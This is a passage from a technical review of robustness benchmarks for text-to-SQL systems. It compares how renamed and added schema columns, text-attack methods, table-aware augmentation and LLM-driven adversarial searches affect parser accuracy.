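| WikiSQL | CESQL | 84.3% | 52.2% | 71.2% |
| WTQ | SQUALL | 44.1% | 22.8% | 32.9% |
| CoSQL | EditSQL | 39.9% | 13.3% | 30.5% |
| CoSQL | IGSQL | 44.1% | 16.4% | 32.8% |
| SParC | EditSQL | 47.2% | 30.5% | 40.2% |
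| SParC | IGSQL | 50.7% | 34.2% | 42.9% |

The paper summarises the results as relative drops. ETA lost 43.2 of its 70.8 points to renaming, a relative drop of 61.0%. Averaged over the nine rows, the relative drop was 53.1% (31.6 points) for renaming columns and 25.6% (15.5 points) for adding them.

The averages hide large differences. Renaming cut EditSQL's accuracy by two-thirds on CoSQL but by about a third on SParC, even though the two datasets share their tables. Pi and colleagues don't explain why. Six of the nine rows use the same 81 edited tables, so the nine rows are not independent tests.

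Renaming did more damage than adding in every row, which Pi and colleagues attribute to the parsers' reliance on matching words by spelling. The results for the two WikiSQL parsers fit this explanation. SQLova, which takes only the question and the column names as input, lost 54.4 points to renaming. CESQL lost 32.1 points. It also compares the question with the table's contents, which don't change when a column is renamed.

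ETA scored 50.6% on Spider-Syn, which edits the question, and 27.6% on ADVETA's renamed tables. The comparison is rough because Spider-Syn has only about one synonym per question, while ADVETA renames every column that the query uses.

The result for added columns is more surprising, because they don't affect the gold SQL. Chang, Wang and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Dr.Spider*, based on MT-Teql, that parsers are generally robust to such schema edits, yet ADVETA's added columns reduced the parsers' accuracy by a quarter. The difference is in which columns are added. MT-Teql adds an engine number to a table of cars whatever the question is about, whereas ADVETA adds a closely related column for each one the query needs. The distracting sentences of 2017 worked similarly, lowering accuracy because they looked like an answer to the question.

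### Supplying perfect links

Pi and colleagues looked at schema linking to find out where the parsers went wrong. They used ETA, the parser from *Awakening Latent Grounding from Pretrained Language Models for Semantic Parsing* (2021), which learns to link without hand-labelled links. During training, ETA erases words from the question and measures how much each one contributed to predicting that a column was relevant. It then uses these contributions as labels to train its linking module.

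Other researchers had already labelled the correct links for Spider by hand. Pi and colleagues updated these labels for the renamed columns and gave them to ETA in place of its own links.

| Links | Original tables | Renamed columns | Added columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA's own | 70.8% | 27.6% | 39.9% |
| Perfect | 75.2% | 55.7% | 71.3% |

With perfect links, the added columns lower ETA's score by only 3.9 points instead of 30.9. This makes sense because the parser can also use a full set of correct links to tell which columns to ignore. Failed linking therefore accounts for most of the harm from added columns, at least in this parser.

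Perfect links cut the loss from renamed columns by only a little over half, from 43.2 to 19.5 points. Pi and colleagues read the remaining errors and found that ETA still tended to choose tables and columns spelled like words in the question, even though the links it was given pointed to others. The part of the parser that writes the query had therefore also learned to prefer matching spellings, and a better linker alone would not have removed that preference.

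They also scored ETA's own links. On the renamed tables, 85.4% of the links it made between words and columns were correct, but it found only 36.8% of the links it should have made. With added columns, the figures were 86.3% and 60.2%. In both cases it mostly failed to recognise the right column and less often linked to a wrong one. The query that dropped Nationality is probably more typical of ETA's linking errors than the one that picked up Instructor Name and Grade. (They also trained parsers on edited tables, which recovered part of the loss.)

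### Parsers and edits of their time

A program picked ADVETA's edits at random from names that people had written. Despite the word "adversarial" in ADVETA's full name, nobody chose the edits to fool a particular model, and Pi and colleagues say they were not looking for the worst case. A search like TextFooler's would presumably have lowered the scores further. On the other hand, a maintainer rarely renames every column that a query needs at once. Chang and colleagues later reused ADVETA's list of synonyms but renamed only a random selection of the columns.

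The parsers also all predate ChatGPT, and most have to learn the task from one dataset. *A comprehensive evaluation of ChatGPT's zero-shot Text-to-SQL capability* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested newer systems on the Spider part of ADVETA. ChatGPT received the schema and the question without any examples or training on Spider, while the other three systems had trained on Spider. The scores measure execution accuracy, so they are not comparable with the exact match figures above.

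| System | Spider | Spider-Syn | Renamed columns | Added columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B with PICARD | 79.3% | 69.8% | 50.6% | 69.4% |
| RASAT with PICARD | 80.5% | 70.7% | 51.5% | 70.7% |
| RESDSQL-3B with NatSQL | 84.1% | 76.9% | 54.4% | 71.9% |
| ChatGPT | 70.1% | 58.6% | 58.5% | 68.1% |

The three trained systems still lost nearly 30 points to renamed columns, about three to four times what they lost to synonyms in the question. ChatGPT lost between 11 and 12 points to both renamed columns and synonyms, and only 2 points to added columns. It had the lowest score on the original tables and the highest on the renamed ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the trained systems did badly because the edited column names differ so much from those in their training data.

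## Why text attack methods write poor schema edits

ADVETA's annotators needed just under five minutes per table. Training a parser to cope with renamed and added columns requires edited training tables too, and editing WikiSQL's 18,590 training tables at that pace would take about 1,500 hours. TextFooler and BERT-Attack write edits automatically. In the paper that introduced ADVETA, Pi and colleagues tried running them on column names, gave four reasons to expect poor results, and built their own method.

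All four reasons concern word substitution. Attacks that add or reword sentences, or change letters, have other problems with a schema.

### Added columns as distracting sentences

The student table has four column names and no sentences, so a paraphrasing program has nothing to reword. Some database owners do describe each column in a sentence or two. In *Beyond Static Rules* (2026), a language model rewords such descriptions but must not change table or column names. Paraphrase attacks should need few changes to work on these descriptions.

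In a schema, the closest equivalent of a distracting sentence is an added column. The 2017 sentence about Jeff Dean misled a model because it shared most of the question's wording but used different names. An added "Instructor Name" column works the same way next to "Student Name" because it keeps the word "Name" but refers to someone else.

A distracting sentence about a different man and a different game fits easily into a paragraph, because it only has to avoid contradicting the answer. In the student table, each row describes one student's result in one semester, so a new column has to hold another fact about that result and have a value in all five rows. It also has to differ in meaning from every existing column.

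An added column should not make the question ambiguous, but a program can easily break this condition. When Pi and colleagues used an adapted BERT-Attack to suggest columns to add beside "artist", one suggestion was "creator", which a question about artists could equally well refer to.

### Misspelled and abbreviated names

A character attack might turn "Citizenship" into "Citizneship", which would be an ordinary typing error in a question. But no designer would choose that as a column name, and every query would have to copy it exactly. If a spelling checker restored "Citizenship" before the parser read the schema, the parser would write a query for a column that doesn't exist.

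Designers also delete letters when they abbreviate names, but they follow conventions that random deletion ignores. For *RobuT* (2023), a benchmark of questions about tables, annotators looked up abbreviations on a public website and used one only if it suited the table. *Columbo* (2025) instead expands abbreviated names, such as "sDate" and "uMCode" in a Microsoft sample database used in its tests. It groups related tables and summarises them, and it uses a language model to check whether an abbreviated part of a name has only one possible expansion. The "s" in "sDate", for example, could stand for "start" or "ship".

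Abbreviations are probably more common in practice than in benchmarks. *SQLMorph* (2026) puts about 80% of the names in BIRD's development databases in the most natural of three levels, while companies often use abbreviations and in-house terms.

An abbreviation is a fair test only if a person can still work out what it means, and some real names are too unclear for that even before an attack. *The Case for Text-to-SQL Friendly Logical Database Design* (2026) describes a table called "molecule" whose "label" column marks whether a compound causes cancer with a plus or minus sign. The system answered a question about carcinogenic compounds with an incorrect query, but wrote a correct one after the table was renamed "Chem_Molecules" and the column "carcinogenic_flag". Someone who saw only the original names might have made the same mistake.

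### Two words and no sentence

Word substitution looks like the best candidate, since renaming "Citizenship" to "Nationality" is a word substitution. But several parts of the attacks stop working.

TextFooler first deletes each word in turn to find out which ones the victim model relies on. This step is hardly necessary for a schema, because the gold SQL already shows which columns the query needs, and Pi and colleagues skipped it.

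The test for a successful attack also has to change. TextFooler stops as soon as the model's output changes, but when a column is renamed from "Citizenship" to "Nationality", a correct parser changes its output to select Nationality. An attack on a schema therefore has to update the gold SQL before checking whether the parser's output is wrong.

Jin and colleagues observed that TextFooler's measure of sentence similarity becomes more stable when a text has more than ten words. The version of TextFooler in the TextAttack library skips the sentence check for texts shorter than 15 words. The student table's four column names contain five words in total, so the check would not run even if the attack treated all the names as one text. The only remaining checks on meaning would be the minimum similarity between word vectors and the part-of-speech check.

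The same version never changes words on a stop-word list, which includes "by" and "first". This protects the grammar of a sentence, but it prevents "First name" from becoming "Given name", one of the most natural renamings in ADVETA.

BERT-Attack has no sentence check during its search, but it relies on the surrounding words to suggest replacements. Li and colleagues therefore preferred to attack the longer sentence in each entailment pair, and a column name is much shorter than either sentence.

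Crude substitutions can still make a model fail. *Adversarial Attacks on Tables with Entity Swap* (Koleva, Ringsquandl and Tresp, 2023) used TextAttack's word vectors to find synonyms for column names. The target model reads a table's column names and predicts what kind of thing each column contains, such as athletes. Replacing 20% of the names lowered F1 from 90.2 to 78.4, and replacing all of them lowered it to 51.2. But the paper reports no check that the new names kept the old meanings, so the model may have read some bad names correctly and been marked wrong.

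### Four objections

Pi and colleagues object that text attacks rely on syntactic information that tables lack, such as part-of-speech tags, dependencies and semantic roles. This is only partly true of TextFooler, which uses part-of-speech tags but not dependencies or semantic roles, and it is not true of BERT-Attack, which uses none of the three.

Short technical names also have some grammar. Newman, Decker and colleagues (2021), in *An Ensemble Approach for Annotating Source Code Identifiers with Part-of-speech Tags*, studied names in computer programs, such as "GetUserToken", which is a verb followed by two nouns, the first modifying the second. Tagging the parts of speech in such names is difficult. Their program combined three existing taggers and labelled 84% to 86% of words correctly, but only 75% of whole names, which was still 17 points better than the best single tagger. Column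 names may be easier or harder to tag than the function and variable names in the study.

The rule that uses the tags may be a bigger obstacle than the tagging. In a sentence, a replacement usually needs the same part of speech or the grammar breaks. A column name can be a noun, like "Author", or a participle and a preposition, like "Written by", and ADVETA's annotators often switched between the two. A part-of-speech check would rule out some of their best edits. (TextAttack's version does let nouns and verbs replace each other, but with "by" protected, the nearest it could get is "Author by".)

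The second objection, that the attacks change one word at a time and so can never turn "Written by" into "Author", is true of both attacks but not of text attacks in general. *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a program called CLARE that can also insert a word or merge two neighbouring words. To merge, it replaces both words with a single gap and lets a masked language model fill it. Against BERT on news topics, CLARE succeeded on 79.1% of items, compared with 63.4% for BERT-Attack and 56.1% for TextFooler. Merging could in principle turn "Written by" into "Author", though CLARE would face the same shortage of context as BERT-Attack. Pi and colleagues didn't test CLARE.

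Their third objection, that the attacks can't use the rest of the table, fits TextFooler well. It draws its candidates for "height" from the same list whether the table is about students or mountains. BERT-Attack, by contrast, reads whatever text it receives. In the experiment described below, Pi and colleagues placed each column name in a template that also contained values from the table, so the attacks they tested did see some context. It didn't always help. For the column "region" in a table of clubs, BERT-Attack suggested "member", perhaps because clubs have members. The suggestion suits the table but not the column. (Later work has used larger language models for this. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the table's name and all its column names and types when they asked it for new names.)

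The last objection is that the attacks may replace a word with a related one that isn't equivalent, such as "sales" with "profits". This follows from BERT-Attack's design, because BERT suggests words that fit a position, and both words fit after "the company's". The objection applies less obviously to TextFooler, because its counter-fitted vectors are meant to separate synonyms from other related words.

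Pi and colleagues base this objection on their own observations and don't give a count. They do report a test on SimLex-999, the dataset that distinguishes similarity from association, in which the entailment model used in their method scored 0.70 and counter-fitted vectors scored 0.58. But the 0.58 is for a counter-fitted version of GloVe, a popular set of word vectors. TextFooler uses a different set, which scored 0.74 when Mrkšić and colleagues tested it on SimLex-999. The two papers use different kinds of correlation, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but they give no reason to think TextFooler's vectors are worse than the entailment model at judging pairs of single words.

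The problem more likely comes from how the attacks use the vectors. Most words have only a few synonyms, so most of a word's 15 or 50 nearest neighbours must be words that aren't synonyms. Chiang and Lee's count of the words close to those that TextFooler replaces supports this. Mrkšić and colleagues also list pairs that counter-fitting failed to correct, including "dinner" and "breakfast", and "groom" and "bride", which have separate columns in a marriage register.

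*TrustDABench* (2026), a later benchmark for data analysis, uses a "coexistence test", under which two names are not strict synonyms if they could naturally be separate columns in the same table. "Sales" and "profits" fail because company accounts commonly include both. "Citizenship" and "Nationality" pass in the student table, where a second column would only repeat the first. The test would not work for prose, because writers often use synonyms in the same passage for variety.

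### What the programs suggested

Pi and colleagues print examples from each program. Their own method is Contextualized Table Augmentation. The word-vector method takes near neighbours from ConceptNet Numberbatch, a set of vectors for single words and many phrases.

| Column | Edit | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | Word vectors | Contextualized Table Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| region (of a club) | Rename | member, regional, district | districts, zones, sphere | regionary, location, regions | place, location, district |
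| type | Rename | types, number, style | guy, genus, categories | typeful, example, sort | category, genre, kind |
| song name | Rename | singer name, songs title | ballads denomination, ballads appointments | folk-song name, polynymous | song title, music designation |
| semester | Add | classes, honors, session | sophomore, majoring, freshman | studential, intersession, undergraduate | school, enrollment, university |
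| director (of a film) | Add | designer, operator, composer | officers, padrone, guide | corporate leader, supermanager, executive | producer, scenarist, writer |

TextFooler replaces "type" with "guy", a synonym only in the sense of a kind of person, and "name" with "appointments", which matches only in the sense of naming someone to a post. It makes the same kind of wrong-sense error in reviews. In "ballads denomination", it replaced both words of a short name independently. A reader could guess the meaning of one strange word from the rest of a long review, but here nothing is left of the original name.

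BERT-Attack's "singer name" reads naturally but refers to something else, and a table of singers might already have such a column. "Sophomore" and "padrone" are strange names for added columns because each describes one kind of person rather than an attribute that every row has.

The paper's own method does better in these examples, though "music designation" is an awkward name for a song title. The examples were chosen to illustrate differences, so the table doesn't show how often each program goes wrong.

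### Contextualized Table Augmentation

The alternative takes most of its candidates from real tables. It starts with a retriever built on TAPAS, a version of BERT for tables. Given a table and its questions, the retriever finds the 100 most closely related tables in a collection of 600,000 from the web. A figure in the paper shows it matching a table of students with a table of courses that has a "School Term" column, another table of students with "Age" and "Enroll Year", and a table of medals with "Season".

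The next step uses the Numberbatch vectors to compare the retrieved column names with the column to be edited, and keeps the 20 most similar. These vectors cover phrases, so the program can compare a two-word name as a unit.

A separate step produces more candidate names by replacing words in the column name with synonyms from the Oxford Dictionary. Each word has a 25% chance of staying unchanged. The step stops after 20 candidates or five repeats in a row.

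The candidates are now a mixture of equivalent and associated names, and an entailment model sorts them. The model is RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, trained on MNLI. To give it something like a sentence, the program puts each name into a template with the table's primary entity and the type of data in the column:

Student semester (Text).

Student school term (Text).

The model estimates the probability that the second follows from the first, e₁, and that the first follows from the second, e₂. A name becomes a replacement or an added column according to two thresholds:

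- rename if min(e₁, e₂) ≥ 0.65
- add if max(e₁, e₂) ≤ 0.45

Using both directions helps when one word is broader than the other. "Sparrow" implies "bird", but "bird" does not imply "sparrow", so the lower of the two scores should be small. The program also compares each proposed new column with every existing column, so that the new column doesn't duplicate one that is not being edited.

The same drawing gives scores for four candidates for "Semester":

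| Candidate | e₁ | e₂ | Lower score | Higher score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School term | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.94 | Rename |
| Academic year | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.85 | Rename |
| Season | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.55 | Discard |
| Age | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.21 | Add |

"School term" is a good new name and "Age" is a reasonable extra column. "Season" falls between the thresholds, so the program uses it for neither edit. "Academic year" barely qualifies as a new name, but it shouldn't. A year contains more than one semester, a table could easily have both columns, and the values under the new name would be "Fall" and "Spring". The entailment model can't detect the last problem because its input doesn't include the values. Pi and colleagues left them out after finding that they made the model's decisions much less accurate.

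The primary entity was the most important part of the template. If a table has no labelled entity, another model chooses one of 48 categories from the caption, column names and values. Three people rated these choices for 100 tables, giving an average score of 4.13 out of 5.

A pilot study tested whether the entailment model gives higher scores to better replacements, using names from ADVETA's annotators, near neighbours from the word vectors, and random column names. When the model was trained on MNLI, the average e₁ was 77.1 out of 100 for the annotators' names, 52.2 for the near neighbours and 16.5 for the random names. When it was trained on RTE, an older entailment dataset, the averages were 48.5, 45.7 and 43.0, which hardly separate good names from random ones.

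They also tried ten difficult pairs they made up. "Book author" and "Book written by" scored 97.8, while "People killed" and "People injured" scored 2.1, and "Company sales" and "Company profits" scored 1.9. As they expected, "Airline code" and "Airline number" scored high, at 82.3, though a coexistence test might well reject that pair.

### Training parsers on the edits

Pi and colleagues compared the methods by using each to make extra training data. For each question, they kept the original table and added one copy with renamed columns and another with new columns, which tripled the training set. They trained a parser from scratch on each method's training set and tested it on the original tables and on ADVETA. The scores are exact match, averaged over five runs.

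| Extra training data | WikiSQL: original | Renamed | Added | WTQ: original | Renamed | Added | Spider: original | Renamed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 27.2 | 66.2 | 44.1 | 22.8 | 32.9 | 70.8 | 27.6 | 39.9 |
| BERT-Attack | 80.1 | 56.8 | 77.9 | 43.9 | 33.6 | 42.8 | 68.1 | 26.9 | 43.1 |
| TextFooler | 80.5 | 57.7 | 77.7 | 43.7 | 35.2 | 42.6 | 67.9 | 28.4 | 42.2 |
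| Word vectors | 80.8 | 60.7 | 78.2 | 43.4 | 36.8 | 42.2 | 68.3 | 30.1 | 43.3 |
| Contextualized Table Augmentation | 81.2 | 69.2 | 79.9 | 44.1 | 41.8 | 44.6 | 69.8 | 35.8 | 50.6 |

The paper's own method scores best on every measure of robustness and loses the least accuracy on the original tables. But the text attacks also help. On WikiSQL, training on their edits more than doubled the score on renamed columns and recovered over half of the accuracy lost to renaming. Even poor synonyms seem to teach a parser not to rely on identical spelling.

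On Spider, edits from BERT-Attack and TextFooler did almost nothing to help the parser with renamed columns. It scored 27.6 without them, slightly less with BERT-Attack's edits and slightly more with TextFooler's, and both differences were within the variation between runs. Pi and colleagues attribute the difference between datasets to subject matter. WikiSQL and WTQ have similar subjects in training and testing, whereas Spider tests a parser on databases from other fields. Their own method recovered only about a fifth of the loss from renaming on Spider.

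They also note that simple word vectors beat the two text attacks, which is clearly true for renaming on WikiSQL and WTQ. For added columns, the three methods are practically tied. On WTQ, both text attacks scored slightly higher than word vectors, but by less than the variation between runs. The word vectors are also more capable than "simple" suggests, because their vocabulary includes phrases, which avoids the problem of handling one word at a time.

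Gan and colleagues' defence against reworded questions, which gives each column several names, did not help when columns were renamed or added. With hand-chosen names, the parser scored 27.3 on renamed columns, about the same as without the defence, and 35.3 on added columns, 4.6 points worse than without it. These names were synonyms for the original column names, so they may not have covered ADVETA's new ones. Extra names could also give a parser more chances to match the wrong column.

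Training on edited tables helped with edited questions. The parser ETA scored 50.6 on Spider-Syn, where the questions contain synonyms, and 60.4 after training with Contextualized Table Augmentation. That is close to the several-names defence's best result on Spider-Syn, which relied on the same synonyms that appear in the questions.

Most of the improvement seems to come from schema linking. On renamed tables, training with word vectors raised the share of correct links that ETA found from 36.8% to 40.2%. Training with the new method raised it to 50.8%, so ETA still missed about half of the links.

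### Which parts mattered

Pi and colleagues also ran their method without the retriever, and then without the entailment model. Comparing these results with those of the word-vector method helps show which of the four objections matter most.

| Method | WikiSQL: renamed | Added | WTQ: renamed | Added | Spider: renamed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69.2 | 79.9 | 41.8 | 44.6 | 35.8 | 50.6 |
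| Without retriever | 68.1 | 78.1 | 40.6 | 42.1 | 34.7 | 43.0 |
| Without entailment model | 61.3 | 78.6 | 36.9 | 43.1 | 29.8 | 47.8 |
| Word vectors | 60.7 | 78.2 | 36.8 | 42.2 | 30.1 | 43.3 |

Without the entailment model, the method performs about as well as word vectors at renaming, so nearly all of its advantage comes from distinguishing equivalent names from associated ones. The retriever adds only about one point.

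Without the retriever, the method takes all its new names from the dictionary, replacing one word at a time as TextFooler does. Like TextFooler, this version can't turn "Written by" into "Author", but it scores 34.7 on Spider, compared with 35.8 for the complete method and 28.4 for TextFooler. Changing one word at a time therefore seems to be a minor handicap, at least for making training data. Having a reliable check on the result matters much more.

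The rest of the table still matters, because the entailment model needs evidence that the table is about students. But a single word such as "Student" may supply most of the context needed for renaming.

The pattern is different for added columns. On Spider, the retriever contributes 7.6 points and the entailment model 2.8. Finding a believable extra column depends on knowing what similar tables contain, which a list of synonyms doesn't provide.

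### What the comparison measured

This experiment tests the edits as training data, not as attacks. Nobody tested a parser on the tables that TextFooler or BERT-Attack had edited, and neither attack could query a victim model or choose the edits that harmed it most. The results therefore don't show whether a search with TextFooler would fool a parser, though Koleva and colleagues' figures suggest that it might often do so. "Poor" edits here are ones that prepare a parser for human-written names less well than edits from a method that reads the table.

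Pi and colleagues also adapted the attacks to edit schemas. To rename a column, each program picked from its 15 nearest candidates, and to add a column, it picked from those ranked between 15th and 50th. Neither attack was designed to add columns, and a lower rank does not guarantee a different meaning. They also discarded the word fragments that the original BERT-Attack combines into whole words, and added checks on part of speech and sentence similarity that it doesn't use during its search. Their templates included values from the table, although values had made their own entailment model less accurate. They didn't test whether the attacks would do better without the values.

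The test of added columns favours Pi and colleagues' method, because ADVETA's annotators chose those columns from lists made by the same retriever and reranker that produced the training columns. Pi and colleagues argue that the collection of 600,000 tables is too large for the same table to turn up often, and that Spider's training and test databases cover different subjects. Exact repetition is therefore unlikely, but the training and test columns could still be similar in style. The renaming test avoids this problem because the annotators thought of the names themselves, and the method still beat TextFooler there by 6.6 to 11.5 points.

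## From 2023: wider benchmarks and edits written by language models

Pi and colleagues gave four reasons why text attacks are poorly suited to tables. They had TextFooler and BERT-Attack in mind, and neither program uses much of the table it edits. A large language model can process the whole schema and some of the rows before it generates a name. If those names are good, word substitution does suit schemas, and the weakness was in the programs of 2018 to 2020.

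### Dr.Spider's seventeen test sets

Chang and colleagues built Dr.Spider from Spider's development questions. Its 17 test sets contain about 15,000 pairs of original and edited items, and each set applies one kind of edit. Three sets edit the database, nine edit the question and five edit the SQL.

Two of the database sets rename columns, using synonyms from ADVETA's list and abbreviations from a public website. For example, "ranking-points" can become "rank-pts". A program renames randomly chosen columns, rewrites the gold SQL to match, and repeats this up to five times. It keeps only the questions whose gold SQL uses a renamed column.

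The other database set changes how the data are stored. A full name can become a first name and a last name, a "sex" column can become a true-or-false "is_male", and "age" can become "birthyear". Attacks on prose have no counterpart to this, because the values change along with the name. The query may also need more than a new column name. To find the youngest singer, the original query sorts by age in ascending order, but the new one has to sort by birth year in descending order.

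Chang and colleagues used a language model to create the question sets. Crowdworkers first paraphrased 100 Spider questions five times each, working from a short description of the database instead of its schema. Only 270 of the 500 paraphrases kept the exact meaning. The researchers sorted these into nine types, such as replacing a column's name with a synonym or only implying it ("Which teachers" for "the name of teachers"). They then gave examples of each type to OPT, an open model with 66 billion parameters, which wrote 20 new paraphrases per question. After automatic filtering, reviewers who knew SQL accepted 63% of the remaining paraphrases. The crowdworkers' rate was lower, at 54%, but their paraphrases had not been filtered first.

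The five SQL sets change the question's meaning with as few word changes as possible. For example, "3 youngest winners" becomes "8 youngest winners", and the gold SQL changes to match. PICARD, then the best system on Spider, handled the 3 correctly but treated the 8 as an age. These sets test for overstability, as the distracting sentences of 2017 did.

The table shows execution accuracy before and after the edits. PICARD was trained on Spider, but Codex, an OpenAI model trained on program code, was not.

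| Edit | Pairs | PICARD | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column synonyms | 2,619 | 73.0 → 56.5 | 68.9 → 62.0 |
| Column abbreviations | 2,853 | 74.9 → 64.7 | 70.2 → 68.6 |
| Data stored differently | 382 | 88.7 → 43.7 | 78.8 → 51.6 |
| Average, database sets | | 78.9 → 55.0 | 72.6 → 60.7 |
| Average, question sets | | 76.0 → 65.0 | 75.3 → 60.8 |
| Average, SQL sets | | 76.3 → 74.0 | 74.6 → 73.1 |

PICARD and Codex are long out of date, but two of these results still help to explain later ones. PICARD lost 16.5 points to synonyms here and 28.7 on ADVETA, which renames every column the query uses, so the loss seems to grow with the share of the schema that changes. Abbreviations hardly affected Codex. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because Codex had seen many abbreviated schemas in GitHub code, though they call this explanation subjective.

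### The same test in 2026

In *VCoT-SQL*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) tested three open models of about 7 billion parameters on the 17 sets. They had trained the models to reason through a query clause by clause, using only examples whose reasoning had passed automatic checks. The table shows how many points each system lost.

| System | Database edits | Question edits | SQL edits |
|---|---|---|---|
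| PICARD | 23.9 | 11.0 | 2.3 |
| Codex | 11.9 | 14.5 | 1.5 |
| VCoT-SQL on DeepSeek-Coder | 16.6 | 11.6 | 2.0 |
| VCoT-SQL on Qwen2.5-Coder | 12.5 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| VCoT-SQL on XiYanSQL | 13.5 | 10.7 | 2.4 |

The newer systems score much higher. The one built on XiYanSQL answered 73.5% of questions correctly after database edits, compared with PICARD's 55.0%. But database edits still lower the accuracy of all three newer systems more than any other kind of edit does, and reworded questions lower it by about the same amount as they did for PICARD.

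The VCoT-SQL paper blames schema linking. Before writing a query, the system discards most of the schema, keeping only columns that appear in a rough draft of the query, have names or descriptions with embeddings close to the question's, or contain a value the question mentions. On BIRD's unedited schemas, this filter keeps 98% of the tables and columns the gold SQL needs, but renaming one of them could make the filter drop it.

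But new names may not be the main cause. The database average counts the 382 pairs with differently stored data as heavily as the 2,853 pairs with abbreviations. If each pair counted equally, PICARD's loss would be about 15 points instead of 24. The VCoT-SQL paper gives only the averages, so changes such as "age" to "birthyear" may cause much of the loss it reports.

### Can a language model rename a column?

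In Dr.Spider, a language model reworded the questions, while dictionaries, rules and experts supplied the database edits. RobuT (2023) has both kinds of edit from people and from language models, which allows a direct comparison of the two sources.

RobuT tests models that read a table and answer the question directly, without writing SQL. Fifteen graduate students worked on the development sets of WTQ, WikiSQL and a set of conversations about tables. The ten kinds of edit include new or abbreviated column names, shuffled rows and columns, added columns, columns split in two, and reworded questions. The researchers left the cell values alone because changing them might change the answer. When rewording questions, the students could see a model's answers and had to find wording that changed them. The new column names were not chosen this way.

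The next table covers WTQ. TAPEX had trained on tables, while GPT-3 saw only two worked examples.

| Edit | TAPEX | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Column synonyms | 54.3 → 48.4 | 41.7 → 39.9 |
| Column abbreviations | 50.4 → 44.3 | 41.5 → 39.2 |
| Column added | 57.4 → 50.4 | 41.3 → 36.8 |
| Column split | 61.2 → 47.8 | 43.1 → 37.4 |
| Rows shuffled | 56.9 → 45.7 | 42.9 → 38.5 |
| Words in the question | 54.7 → 49.2 | 41.2 → 40.3 |

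GPT-3 lost less accuracy, but it also started lower. It was tested on only 200 questions per kind of edit, so its loss of 1.8 points to synonyms amounts to about four questions. Splitting a column lowered both models' accuracy the most.

The researchers then prompted GPT-3 and Codex to make the same edits as the students. For column renaming, they gave the model ten of the students' edits as examples, then a new table's column names and first two rows. Two evaluators rated 100 edits of each kind from each source on a scale of 1 to 5. The table shows the share of edits with an average rating of at least 4, and the cost of 100 edits.

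| Edit | People | Language model | Cost, people | Cost, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column synonyms | 95.5% | 90.0% | $60 | $1.50 |
| Column abbreviations | 90.5% | 82.5% | $60 | $1.50 |
| Column added | 92.0% | 70.0% | $30 | $8.50 |
| Column split | 90.0% | 63.5% | $100 | $6.00 |
| Words in the question | 96.0% | 90.0% | $80 | $1.50 |

This answers much of the question about renaming, because once the program could read the header and a couple of rows, its new column names were as good as the words it substituted in questions. Adding and splitting columns were harder, perhaps because the model also has to produce believable contents for the new columns. The models behind these results are several years old, and current ones would presumably do better.

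RobuT also compares the edits as training data. On renamed columns, TAPEX scored 48.4 with no extra training, 51.0 after training on rule-based edits, and 52.5 after training on the language models' edits. On word changes in questions, it scored 49.2 with no extra training, 51.0 after training on BERT-Attack's edits, and 52.4 after training on the language models' edits. The language models' advantage was about the same in both cases, so BERT-Attack's edits were also less effective on prose, the kind of text the method was designed for.

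Language models now write many of the schema edits that researchers test. Zhang and colleagues combined GPT models with ordinary programs to make the edits for EvoSchema. In *TrustDABench*, one model picks a suitable edit from a fixed list, another runs code to apply it to the files, and a third checks the result without being told what changed. Ten experts then reviewed the edits that passed and kept about 86%.

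The model under test can also inspect the files and run code, so the results may not hold for text-to-SQL. Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model released in 2026, failed 9.1% of the tasks it had solved before the edits, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed 13.2%. Renaming a column was one of the weakest edits. For all eight models tested, the most harmful edit was adding rows explicitly labelled as not being data.

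### A search that stores what worked

Apart from RobuT's reworded questions, the work covered so far in this section applies edits without checking whether they cause errors. *Beyond Static Rules*, from July 2026, searches for edits that do cause errors, as TextFooler and BERT-Attack did, but with a language model in place of the thesaurus. Its method, SAGE, is unrelated to the 2020 method of the same name, which trained a network to turn gold SQL into misleading questions.

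SAGE starts from questions the victim model answers correctly. For each one, Qwen3-32B, an open model, proposes three reasons why the victim might fail, such as confusion over which column to choose. SAGE then looks up the five most similar entries in a store of known failure patterns, which initially contains patterns from Dr.Spider, Spider-Syn and ADVETA. Using these as a guide, Qwen3-32B edits either the question (along with any hints supplied with it), the columns the query needs, or the other columns.

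A second prompt to Qwen3-32B checks that the edit has not changed the correct answer. If it passes and the victim's query now returns the wrong result, SAGE summarises the failure as a general pattern and adds it to the store, merging near-duplicates. SAGE retries ideas that caused no failure in the next round, on all three parts of the input. The search runs for three rounds.

The table shows the share of solved questions on which SAGE found at least one failure. The "fixed patterns" columns give the results of the same procedure when the store is not updated.

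| Victim model | BIRD, fixed patterns | BIRD, SAGE | Spider, fixed patterns | Spider, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 12 billion parameters | 54.07% | 84.45% | 52.16% | 66.32% |
| Inf-rl-qwen, 32 billion | 45.84% | 68.95% | 27.12% | 48.07% |
| OmniSQL, 32 billion | 52.06% | 77.53% | 40.10% | 60.97% |
| Average | 50.66% | 76.98% | 39.79% | 58.45% |

Some of the Spider figures are inconsistent. Gemma-3's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 12.4%, which implies that it failed on about 85% of the questions it had solved, not 66%. Inf-rl-qwen's accuracy fell from 87.7% to 56.2%, which implies 36%, not 48%. The BIRD figures for SAGE are consistent.

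The comparison with fixed patterns also seems to favour SAGE. On BIRD, SAGE found failures on 54.07% of Gemma-3's solved questions after one round, 72.54% after two and 84.45% after three. The fixed-patterns result for Gemma-3 is identical to SAGE's result after one round, so the fixed-patterns version probably had fewer tries. A separate experiment tested each model with a store built from its own failures, and may be a better guide to the value of the stored patterns. These stores beat the fixed patterns by 10.9 to 18.5 points. Only about a tenth of the failures fell outside the usual categories of text-to-SQL errors.

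Patterns collected from Gemma-3 also worked on GPT-4o, a larger model that OpenAI released in 2024. In a single round, they exposed failures on 65.8% of the BIRD questions GPT-4o had solved.

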